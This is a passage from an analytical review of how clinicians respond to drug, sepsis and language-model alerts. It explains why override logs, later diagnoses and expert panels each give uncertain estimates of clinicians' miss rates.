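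The 0.5% figure may also have a simple explanation. The hospital had previously classed the severe interactions as "hard stops", combinations that the software should not let a prescriber order at all. If the criteria were based on the view that nobody should combine these drugs, nearly every override would fail them.

In Riyadh, the sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, so 40 egg-allergy alerts counted slightly more than 37 duplicate-drug alerts, even though duplicate-drug alerts were thousands of times more common. Weighting each type by its number of overrides would raise the approval rate from 79.5% to about 87%. But in a random pilot sample of 92 alerts, the researchers approved only 59%. The mix of alerts can't explain that gap, because most of the pilot alerts should have been duplicate-drug alerts, which had a high approval rate in the main review. Alsaidan and colleagues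 developed their criteria during the pilot, and the standard may have shifted before the main review.

### From bad overrides to missed alerts

Even a perfect review of overrides gives only the share of overrides that were mistakes. To calculate a human error probability, an analyst also needs to know how many correct alerts clinicians accepted.

The log can partly fill this gap because it records how many alerts clinicians accepted, which is the maximum number of right alerts they could have accepted. An alert is right here if reviewers thought the prescriber should have followed it. In Edrees and colleagues' data, the weighted approval rate implies about 4,900 inappropriate overrides, and prescribers accepted only 693 alerts. Even if all 693 acceptances were correct, prescribers overrode about 4,900 of 5,600 right alerts, or 88%. If some of the acceptances were mistakes, the miss rate was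 higher.

This minimum is high because prescribers accepted so few alerts. In the Boston outpatient study, they accepted 47.4%. If the 600 reviewed overrides were typical, prescribers inappropriately overrode about 25 of every 100 alerts, and the miss rate could be from 34% to 100%.

Both calculations treat an override as final as soon as the prescriber clicks. But in a quarter of the high-priority overrides that reviewers examined, the patient never received the drug. Someone may have corrected the order in time, so the miss rate for the whole prescribing process could be lower than the rate for the prescriber's first response.

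A review of overrides provides no information about mistaken acceptances. In the Boston intensive care study, doctors accepted nearly 98% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. The researchers plausibly suggest that these alerts may have been the most specific to the patient. But the reviewers looked only at a selection of 21 overrides of these alerts, judged three appropriate, and didn't check whether doctors who accepted the alerts had given up a drug their patients needed.

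### Finding false allergy alerts without reading charts

Medication records offer a faster way to check some alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* used them to look for false allergy alerts among those from the Birmingham hospital in 2023. The researchers reasoned that a new alert about a drug was probably false if the patient had already received the drug and seemed to tolerate it.

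In 70% of alerts, records showed that the patient had received the drug before, though in some cases only before staff recorded the allergy. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy, and in 56% the patient received it again under a later order. The researchers conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts.

The lower figure is more convincing because a dose given before anyone recorded the allergy may have caused the reaction that led to the record. This possibility applies mainly when the order matches the recorded allergen exactly, which happened in 9.7% of alerts. A dose given after the allergy was recorded is better evidence of tolerance, and repeated doses are better still, because staff would probably have stopped a drug that kept making the patient ill.

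The researchers presumed that patients tolerated a drug if medication records showed they had received it. They didn't read charts to see whether a patient had developed a rash, needed an antihistamine or received the drug under special supervision. A patient with a recorded opioid allergy may itch after every dose but keep taking the drug because the pain is worse. The alert would then be accurate and the override reasonable.

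If all the alerts in the 52% group were false, at most 48% of the hospital's allergy alerts were right. The true share could be far lower, since the researchers had no similar test for the remaining alerts. Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts that year, so if more than 1,074 were right, they must have overridden at least the difference. A chart review of a few hundred alerts from the remaining 48% would help to estimate how many correct alerts they overrode.

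### A review that included acceptances

Park and colleagues used a version of McCoy's framework to review both overridden and accepted alerts in the Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse independently assessed 382 passive drug alerts. According to the log, physicians had overridden 200 of them and accepted 182.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Undecided |
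|---|---|---|---|
| Alert right (28) | 13 accepted | 15 overridden | 0 |
| Alert wrong (354) | 340 overridden | 8 accepted | 6 |

Physicians mistakenly overrode 15 of the 28 right alerts, a miss rate of 54%. They responded inappropriately to 8 of the 354 wrong alerts (2.3%), and the researchers classed these responses as unintended adverse consequences. Physicians overrode 92.9% of all 382 alerts, but only 6% of their responses were inappropriate.

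The physicians missed more than half of the correct alerts. Neither the override rate nor the 6% error rate shows this, although the first makes them look careless and the second makes them look excellent. If they had ignored the system completely, they would have made 28 errors instead of 23, and their error rate would still have been only 7.3%.

With 28 correct alerts and 355 overrides, the number of mistaken overrides could have been anywhere from 1 to 28. Reviewers had to read the charts to determine that the number was 15.

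#### The acceptances that weren't

Knowing whether an alert was logged as overridden or accepted was almost useless for finding the correct alerts. Reviewers judged the alert correct in 14 of the 200 logged overrides (7.0%) and 14 of the 182 logged acceptances (7.7%). Judging by these figures, the physicians couldn't tell correct alerts from incorrect ones.

The log counted withdrawn orders as acceptances even when physicians re-entered them within 48 hours. After reclassifying these cases, Park and colleagues counted 355 overrides. At most 200 of these could have come from the logged overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 logged acceptances (85%) were overrides under this wider definition.

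After this correction, the physicians appear much better at judging alerts. Of the 21 alerts they actually accepted, 13 were right (62%), compared with 15 of the 355 they overrode (4%). This difference didn't show in the log because the few real acceptances were mixed with many repeat orders.

The criteria may exaggerate the difference, though, because a right alert also had to have helped the physician with the prescription. An alert that the physician ignored can hardly have helped, so reviewers may have been more willing to call accepted alerts right. They evidently didn't apply this requirement strictly, or they would have found no mistaken overrides. If it influenced them, the true miss rate would be higher than 54%.

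#### How far to trust the 54%

The figure applies only to the alerts that Park and colleagues selected. Of the 728 medications that had triggered alerts, they chose 20 whose alerts physicians often overrode, because the researchers expected these alerts to be less relevant. Those 20 accounted for 44% of all alerts. The researchers excluded drug interactions and alerts that would have been hard to assess, such as those about drugs with a wide range of acceptable doses. For each medication, they took up to ten logged overrides and ten logged acceptances, however often its alert fired. Estimating a rate for the whole department would require reweighting these alerts and sampling the excluded ones.

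The estimate is also based on only 28 right alerts. Even if they were a simple random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

Disagreement among the reviewers adds to the uncertainty. Their κ was 0.47 for whether the alert was right and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. These values are hard to interpret when one verdict is rare. If two hypothetical reviewers each called 7% of alerts right, a κ of 0.47 would mean they agreed on 93% of alerts, compared with about 87% by chance. But when one called an alert right, the other would agree only about half the time. If each called 6% of responses inappropriate and κ was 0.28, the second reviewer would confirm only about a third of the errors the first had found.

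The Seoul reviewers settled their differences by discussion, and a few different decisions would have changed the miss rate. If they had decided that 5 of the 15 mistaken overrides involved wrong alerts, the rate would have been 10 out of 23, or 43%. If they had judged five more of the overridden alerts to be right, it would have been 20 out of 33, or 61%. In either case, physicians would still have missed a substantial share of the right alerts.

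McCoy's reviewers had similar difficulties. HealthExec reports that they agreed on 85% of alerts and 78% of responses. Agreement was higher in many of the override-only studies, perhaps because those reviewers often had detailed rules for each type of alert and a stated override reason to check. The Seoul reviewers had no stated reasons, so they had to work out from the chart what a physician might have been thinking.

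### Patient harm as a check on the reviewers

Reviewers can be wrong, so some researchers have checked whether patients came to more harm after overrides that reviewers had judged inappropriate. They usually count adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a medicine. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists five studies that looked for such events, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

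The Boston intensive care study was the most careful of the studies described here. It ran from July 2016 to April 2017 and included 2,448 overrides. In the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug, researchers followed the chart for as long as the order stayed active. They then gave a summary to two reviewers, who did not know whether the override had been classed as appropriate and judged whether the drug had caused harm.

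The reviewers found 56 adverse events, at a rate of 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. This is good evidence that the reviewers' criteria identified the more dangerous situations.

The study is weaker evidence that the overrides caused the harm. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 events as definitely due to the drug. Most of the serious events were a lengthening of the QTc interval, a measurement on a heart tracing that indicates a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is too long. The researchers counted any QTc above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, but they also used the patient's QTc before treatment as one criterion for judging whether an override was appropriate. A patient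 who starts with a long QTc is more likely to fail that criterion and more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds later, whatever the doctor prescribes.

In the one life-threatening event, a patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, already above the limit. A doctor overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's HIV drug ritonavir. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The drug combination may have contributed, but the chart can't show what would have happened without it, and the statistical model didn't adjust for the starting QTc.

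Edrees and colleagues found a smaller difference for high-priority interactions. Among 423 overrides after which patients received the drugs, adverse events followed 9.4% of the 212 inappropriate overrides (about 20) and 4.3% of the 211 appropriate ones (about 9).

Using harm as the test of error would give very different results from reviewers' judgments. In those data, it would identify 29 errors, while reviewers found about 212. Nine of the 29 would be overrides that reviewers had approved, and more than 90% of the overrides they had rejected would be missed. In intensive care, if both event rates refer to patients who received the drug, roughly three-quarters of the adverse events followed appropriate overrides, because those were much more common.

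A bad decision does not always harm the patient. The drug may never reach the patient, as happened after a third of the intensive care overrides and a quarter of the high-priority ones, perhaps because a pharmacist noticed the problem or the doctor reconsidered. Even when the patient takes the drug, harm may be unlikely. If a combination injures one patient in 50, 49 out of 50 needless exposures will cause no injury. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* therefore describes inappropriate overrides by the risks they created. Of the 158 it identified, 45 exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 to serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to excess serotonin, and 26 to heart damage.

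Harm can also appear too late for the study to record. Interactions with simvastatin were common among the intensive care alerts, and the researchers noted that muscle damage would usually take longer to develop than a typical stay in intensive care. They stopped looking for harm when the patient left hospital, so the frail patient from the clarithromycin example could go home with no recorded injury and develop muscle pain a week later.

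An override that led to harm wasn't necessarily wrong either. Three of the four definite events in intensive care followed exact allergy matches, including a flushing reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. A doctor treating a severe infection might know the patient had such a reaction before and still reasonably choose vancomycin because the alternatives were worse. Whether the override was an error depends on what the doctor knew and which other drugs were available when the alert appeared.

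## Sepsis alert logs compared with later diagnoses

Sepsis alerts are easier to check than drug alerts. Reviewers can disagree about whether a drug alert was right even when they know everything that happened to the patient, because the answer depends partly on how much risk they consider acceptable. A sepsis alert is a prediction that the patient has sepsis or soon will, and test results and the patient's progress over the following days usually make it clearer whether the prediction was right. A hospital can then use a computer to apply one definition of sepsis to every patient's record and match the results to the alert log. This can cover tens of thousands of alerts, both accepted and overridden, without anyone reading charts.

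### TREWS at five hospitals

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, compared later diagnoses with sepsis alert logs from five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. A TREWS alert is a passive icon in the patient list. Confirming that the patient currently has sepsis counts as an acceptance, and dismissing the alert counts as an override.

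TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591. Clinicians evaluated 28,243 of the flagged visits (89%), though only 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 10,644, or 38% of those they evaluated.

The later search of the records found sepsis in 9,805 visits, of which TREWS had flagged 8,033. When clinicians evaluated an alert for one of these patients, they confirmed it 71% of the time (5,388 alerts). This implies that they evaluated about 7,600 alerts for patients with sepsis and dismissed about 2,200 of them. Clinicians also confirmed 5,256 alerts for patients without the later diagnosis.

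| | Confirmed | Dismissed | Total evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later diagnosed with sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 | about 7,600 |
| Not diagnosed with sepsis | 5,256 | about 15,400 | about 20,650 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

If the later diagnoses are correct, the probability of a mistaken override was about 29% and that of a mistaken acceptance about 25%. The first figure follows from the reported 71%. The second is calculated from the totals in the study's 2021 preprint, later published in *Nature Medicine*.

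The miss rate could be calculated only because each response was linked to the same patient's diagnosis. The override rate (62%) and the precision (about 27%) alone are consistent with any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

Total error was about 26%, almost the same as if clinicians had dismissed every alert (27%). But they were clearly doing better than that, since they confirmed alerts nearly three times as often for patients with sepsis as for the rest. The total also gives equal weight to mistaken dismissals, which can delay antibiotics for someone who urgently needs them, and mistaken confirmations, which can lead to antibiotics the patient doesn't need. Henry and colleagues had no measure of over-prescription, so it's unclear how many of the 5,256 patients received unnecessary treatment.

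Henry and colleagues call the tool's precision high because clinicians confirmed about one in three evaluated alerts. This treats the clinician's answer as correct, as software teams tend to do with overrides. Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong when judged by the later diagnosis.

The comparison also reveals patients missing from the response log. TREWS never flagged 1,772 (18%) of the visits with sepsis, and clinicians recorded no evaluation for another 400 to 500 that it did flag. Clinicians may still have recognized the sepsis in those flagged visits, because they could notice the icon and start treatment without opening the page.

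### Which true cases clinicians dismissed

To study mistaken dismissals, Henry and colleagues used a narrower group of patients with sepsis. These patients had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within 24 hours after it, and stayed on them for at least four consecutive days or until they died, entered hospice or moved to another acute hospital. Clinicians evaluated 2,463 of these patients' alerts within three hours and dismissed 712 (29%), the same share as in the larger group.

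A long course of antibiotics is good evidence that the doctors came to believe the patient had an infection, so the matching figure gives some support to the diagnoses. But the selection leaves out the most serious mistakes, because it excludes patients who got no antibiotics in the 24 hours after a clinician dismissed the alert. In all 712 dismissals, someone started treatment within a day.

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true case if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in general, or if the alert came between 3pm and 7am. Clinicians who worked in the emergency department or had recently used TREWS were less likely to dismiss one.

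Some of these patterns reflect harder cases. When the usual symptoms are absent, or another serious illness could explain them, a careful doctor may reasonably doubt the alert. The effect of later shifts persisted after adjustment for how patients presented, which suggests that working conditions mattered too. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians were busier in the evening and thought dismissing an alert would be quicker than evaluating the patient and completing the documentation. Their model accounted for recent admissions to the unit, so if workload is the explanation, admissions don't fully measure it.

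Recent users may have learned to recognise good alerts, or they may have become readier to confirm any alert. Either change would reduce dismissals among patients with sepsis, but the second would also increase mistaken confirmations among other patients. This analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### How reliable the later diagnosis is

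No single test can establish whether a patient had sepsis. Hospitals and researchers use several definitions, most of which combine signs of infection with signs of failing organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, against three of these definitions, using the same 198,494 visits at a Massachusetts hospital group.

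| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Precision of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 5.9% |

The precision figures use a cut-off chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms. In the same group of patients, the number counted as having sepsis varied by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the definition used. In a log of responses to the model, changing the definition would also change which dismissals counted as mistakes.

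For TREWS, Henry and colleagues used criteria that allow for other causes of organ failure, though they acknowledge that some patients may still have had a condition that only resembled sepsis. Their narrower group gives a sense of how many cases were uncertain. It contained 3,035 patients with a prompt evaluation before they limited it to those who received at least four days of antibiotics. About a fifth of these patients had a shorter course, and doctors may have stopped treatment for some of them after ruling out an infection.

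If 10% of the later diagnoses among evaluated alerts were wrong, and clinicians had correctly dismissed all of those alerts, the number of mistaken dismissals would fall from about 2,200 to 1,440. Clinicians would still have dismissed 21% of the true cases, down from 29%. This is an extreme case, and the unchanged 29% in the narrower group is some evidence against it.

Timing causes a different problem, because a clinician responding to a TREWS alert judges whether the patient has sepsis now, while the later diagnosis covers the whole hospital stay. If TREWS flags a patient on Monday and the patient does not develop sepsis until Thursday, a clinician who dismisses the alert may be correct and still count as having missed a case.

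The time window used to match alerts to sepsis can greatly change how many alerts count as correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers pop-up alerts from version 1 of the Epic model in two county emergency departments in Houston. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 550 (7.6%) had sepsis begin within the next six hours, but 2,253 (31.4%) had sepsis at some point during the stay. The longer window gives about four times as many correct alerts, and so about four times as many cases in which an override could be recorded as a mistake. The six-hour count is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 1,126 visits with an alert up to six hours before sepsis.

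### When the response affects the diagnosis

Many sepsis definitions treat doctors' orders as evidence of infection. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they usually require a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics as well as organ dysfunction. The TREWS criteria also use orders to identify suspected infection. A clinician who confirms an alert will probably order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition. A clinician who dismisses the alert may order neither, and if nobody else orders them, the patient can't meet the definition, however ill they are. The diagnosis therefore depends partly on the clinician's response to the alert, even though the analyst is using the diagnosis to judge that response.

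Here is an invented example with 1,000 alerts, 250 of them for patients who really have sepsis. Clinicians confirm 150 of those 250 alerts and 150 of the other 750. Three things then happen:

- All 150 patients with confirmed true sepsis receive the diagnosis.
- Of the 100 with dismissed sepsis, 60 get treatment later and receive the diagnosis, while 40 never have the required orders.
- Among the 150 patients with mistaken confirmations, 50 have organ failure from another cause. The cultures and antibiotics that follow the confirmation complete the definition, and they receive the diagnosis too.

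| | True state | According to the later diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 250 | 260 |
| Dismissed among them | 100 (40%) | 60 (23%) |
| Patients without sepsis | 750 | 740 |
| Confirmed among them | 150 (20%) | 100 (14%) |

Both error rates look much lower than they are because the later diagnosis tends to match the clinician's decision, even though the number of sepsis diagnoses is almost correct.

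In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic model while its alerts were live. They recognised that the alerts might influence orders and make the model look more accurate. As reassurance, they point out that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that the new alerts replaced older ones without any other change to the workflow. Both facts make a large new effect less likely. But sepsis rates could also stay steady if some patients gained a diagnosis and others lost one, as in the example, and the older alerts could already have been influencing diagnoses.

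Prompt treatment can also make a correct acceptance look mistaken. If a clinician confirms an alert early and antibiotics stop the infection before any organ begins to fail, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the analyst would count the confirmation as an error. Some of the 5,256 TREWS confirmations without a later diagnosis may be such cases, which would put the true rate of mistaken acceptance below 25%.

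Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently. The record system stored the scores but never showed them to staff, so the scores couldn't influence orders. Silent operation gives a cleaner measure of the model's precision, but it produces no staff responses to score. It also doesn't help with patients whose sepsis goes untreated. Wong and colleagues note that their definition excludes any case that never led to cultures and antibiotics.

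Reviewers could estimate the size of this gap by reading a sample of charts for patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed and who never received the diagnosis. The TREWS data include about 15,400 such patients. If 5% of them had unrecognised sepsis, the miss rate would rise from 29% to about 36%.

### Earlier antibiotics and lower mortality

If confirming an alert leads to faster treatment and fewer deaths, that would be evidence that dismissing a correct alert does harm. Henry and colleagues studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when clinicians dismissed it or didn't evaluate it within that time. Evaluating the alert within three hours, whether to confirm or dismiss it, was associated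 with a reduction of 1.12 hours.

These figures adjust for the patients' age, symptoms, long-term illnesses and severity, among other things. But a confirmation partly reflects the decision to treat. A doctor who is already convinced that a patient has sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics at about the same time, and might have ordered them just as quickly without the alert. Clinicians also confirmed the clearer cases more often, as the results on missing symptoms show. Statistical adjustment can only account for information in the record, and the physicians Henry and colleagues interviewed also relied on what they saw at the bedside.

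*Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026) summarises a related TREWS study that monitored 590,736 patients. Confirmation of an alert within three hours was associated with a 3.3 percentage point fall in hospital mortality, or an 18.7% relative fall. These figures imply a drop from about 17.6% to 14.3%.

A difference of that size would matter a great deal if prompt confirmation caused it. But clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who were severely ill in general, and those patients were more likely to die however clinicians responded to the alerts. Adjusting for severity removes some of this bias, but perhaps not all. Randomising alerts could show whether they save lives, but researchers can't randomly assign a doctor's belief that a patient has sepsis. Henry, another author and Johns Hopkins University also stand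 to receive revenue under a licence with the company Bayesian Health, which is another reason to want independent confirmation of the result.

### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

Even a correct alert may give the doctor no new information. Epic introduced version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Liu reports that in a 2021 validation at the University of Michigan, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

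The validation included 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis. The model flagged 843 of these, and in 183 the patient hadn't received antibiotics in time. The researchers saw this as a sign that the model added little to what clinicians already did. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

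Suppose doctors had seen these alerts and ignored every one. Judged against the later diagnoses, they would have overridden 843 correct alerts, a miss rate of 100%. But they gave timely antibiotics in 660 of those cases (78%) anyway, so at most 183 of the alerts could have led to faster treatment.

The two sides also disagreed about how to identify sepsis. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition relied on billing codes alone, and that these were too imprecise about when sepsis began.

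Later work suggested that version 1 was partly detecting doctors' own suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes an analysis of 77,000 hospitalised adults, in which researchers measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scores included | Higher score for the patient with sepsis |
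|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection. Before that order, version 1 did little better than guessing, so much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from tests and treatments that doctors had already started. This is called leakage, because information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it. Ignoring such an alert is poor evidence of whether the doctor noticed the sepsis.

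The Houston results support the same conclusion. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Another 3,180 visits met the definition of sepsis without an alert. That definition required cultures and antibiotics, so clinicians must have suspected an infection in those patients unaided. Ostermayer and colleagues warn that the live alert may have led clinicians to place some of the orders that defined sepsis in the visits with alerts.

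#### Version 2

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results from 922,754 patients and found a ranking accuracy of 65% for the sepsis model, below the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies had mostly tested its first-generation models, and that the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues was a fairer test of the current sepsis model.

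That study covered 227,091 visits at four US health systems. On the same measure, version 2 scored 82% to 92%, depending on the system, and outperformed version 1 at all four. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test often used to check for sepsis), accuracy fell slightly, to between 80% and 90%. For the cases it caught, the model crossed its alert threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

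Version 2 therefore seems to detect many cases before doctors act, so a doctor who ignores its alerts is more likely to miss useful information. The warning times need some caution because the alerts were live. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the interval partly measures how quickly the doctor responded, and the order might have come later without the alert.

Dutta and colleagues' silent test doesn't have this weakness. When they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, accuracy under the Sepsis-3 definition didn't fall. But accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Version 2 may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, though much less than version 1 did.

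Most of the alerts are still false. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, precision ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems, or roughly three to seven false alerts for every correct one. A clinician with excellent judgement would therefore dismiss most of the alerts.

The score needed to reach that setting ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so an error rate measured at one hospital may not apply to the same software elsewhere. The model also gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each system. A log would contain no useful alert for these patients.

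### Repeated and silenced alerts

A patient usually receives one diagnosis per stay but may trigger many alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much this affects precision. They used 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals where version 2 of the Epic model was running silently. Precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one, when they counted each stay once. It fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, when they assessed predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

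The same choice affects how an analyst scores a clinician. In a hypothetical case, a patient triggers an alert on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evening, and develops sepsis late on Wednesday night. The doctor dismisses the first two alerts and confirms the third. If an alert is right only when sepsis begins within eight hours, all three responses were correct. If it is right whenever the patient has sepsis during the stay, the two dismissals were mistakes. An analyst who kept only the last response from each stay would find no mistakes. Henry and colleagues' TREWS figures count flagged visits, so they don't give an error rate for each time a clinician looked at an alert.

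Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to reduce interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model's ranking accuracy in the hour-by-hour analysis fell from 62% to 53%. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis suppressed alerts closer to its onset.

Silencing alerts also makes some failures hard to attribute. If a doctor correctly dismissed a false alarm at 9am and the patient developed sepsis at 3pm while alerts were still off, the log would show one dismissal followed by a sepsis diagnosis six hours later. An analyst could easily record the dismissal as a mistaken override, although it was correct and the later warning never reached the doctor.

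### Alerts that a team answers

Some hospitals use sepsis alerts to start a discussion. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a tool in two children's emergency departments. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an interruptive alert to the nurse prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a short team discussion of the patient.

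With this arrangement, accepting the alert means calling the huddle, which is separate from agreeing with the prediction. A team that meets, examines the child and decides that it isn't sepsis has followed the alert but rejected its prediction. An error rate would need to count these as two decisions, the second made by the whole team.

Once the tool was introduced, children with sepsis received their first antibiotic after an average of 102 minutes instead of 112, a borderline result that could be due to chance. They received fluids 16.7 minutes sooner. The 30-day death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but the difference was not statistically significant.

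The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If staff had begun to recognise milder cases, the death rate among children with sepsis would fall even if the tool saved nobody. Deaths among children with sepsis fell from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 emergency visits, a much smaller relative drop than in the death rate among children with sepsis. The kinds of illness that brought children to hospital may also have changed during the 2021 to 2024 study. The faster treatment is more encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether the alert, the huddle or something else caused it.

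At a hospital in Qatar, alerts likewise went to a nurse, who informed the physician. Mustafa, Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, found that 659 of 1,922 children admitted in 2019 had an alert on admission. Staff formally managed 54 of the 659 (8.2%) as sepsis cases, but took blood cultures from 529 (80%). The acceptance rate could be 8% if acceptance means starting the full treatment pathway, or 80% if it means testing for infection. Some of those cultures may have been routine.

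The diagnoses were just as uncertain. Physicians who reviewed the records judged that 114 children had sepsis, while 220 met the study's criteria for true sepsis. The paper reports a specificity of 87.6%, meaning that the alert did not fire for that share of children without sepsis. With 220 true cases, an alert that specific could have fired for at most about 430 children, but the paper reports 659. The published figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often staff wrongly rejected an alert.

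## Responses to language-model advice judged by expert panels

Researchers have asked panels of doctors to read patients' notes and judge both a language model's advice and the clinician's response to it. The advice can cover anything in the notes, from a missing blood pressure to the choice of antibiotic, and in most cases no later test shows whether the advice or the clinician's response was right. A sepsis alert is easier to check because it makes a single prediction, which a hospital can compare with a later diagnosis.

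The most detailed work of this kind is on AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training but isn't a doctor.

### What AI Consult records

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. It runs in the background of the clinics' record system. When a clinician finishes typing in certain fields, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colours:

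- Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and the clinician sees a bell and can choose whether to open the message.
- Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can leave the notes unchanged or edit them. The model checks edited notes again and returns a new colour. Penda stores the notes sent to the model, the colours and the final notes, so an analyst can see, for example, that a clinician removed an antibiotic after a red alert. With most drug-alert logs, the analyst would have to look for that change in another file.

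Penda's managers summarised the responses in a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last output in any category was red. This resembles an override rate, but a visit counts as left in red even if the clinician fixed four problems and left a fifth. Whether a problem counts as resolved also depends on the model's output. A visit therefore stays red when a clinician rightly ignores a mistaken alert, and a clinician might clear an alert by adding a reassuring sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. One clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to patient management, so the colour may sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the clinician's edit.

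Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may leave a red alert unresolved because they didn't see it, didn't read it or decided against its advice. In one case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The system didn't yet track whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and red alerts weren't appearing reliably, so it's unclear whether the clinician ever saw the advice.

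### How coaching and learning changed the alerts

The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Fifty-seven clinicians could see AI Consult's output. For the other 49, the tool ran silently and stored the colours it would have shown.

| Share of visits | Clinicians who saw the output | Clinicians who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| First output red, start of study | 45% | 45–50% |
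| First output red, end of study | 35% | 45–50% |
| Left in red, start of study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, end of study | 20% | 40% |

The silent group provides the comparison that Bittmann and colleagues' Heidelberg study of disappearing drug alerts lacked. Even among clinicians who saw nothing, somewhat fewer visits ended in red than began in red, presumably because they filled in missing details during the visit.

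In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who couldn't. Penda then began coaching them. Managers and respected colleagues discussed real cases, and Penda told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%. Greater attention or willingness to follow advice doesn't fully explain the fall, because Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable.

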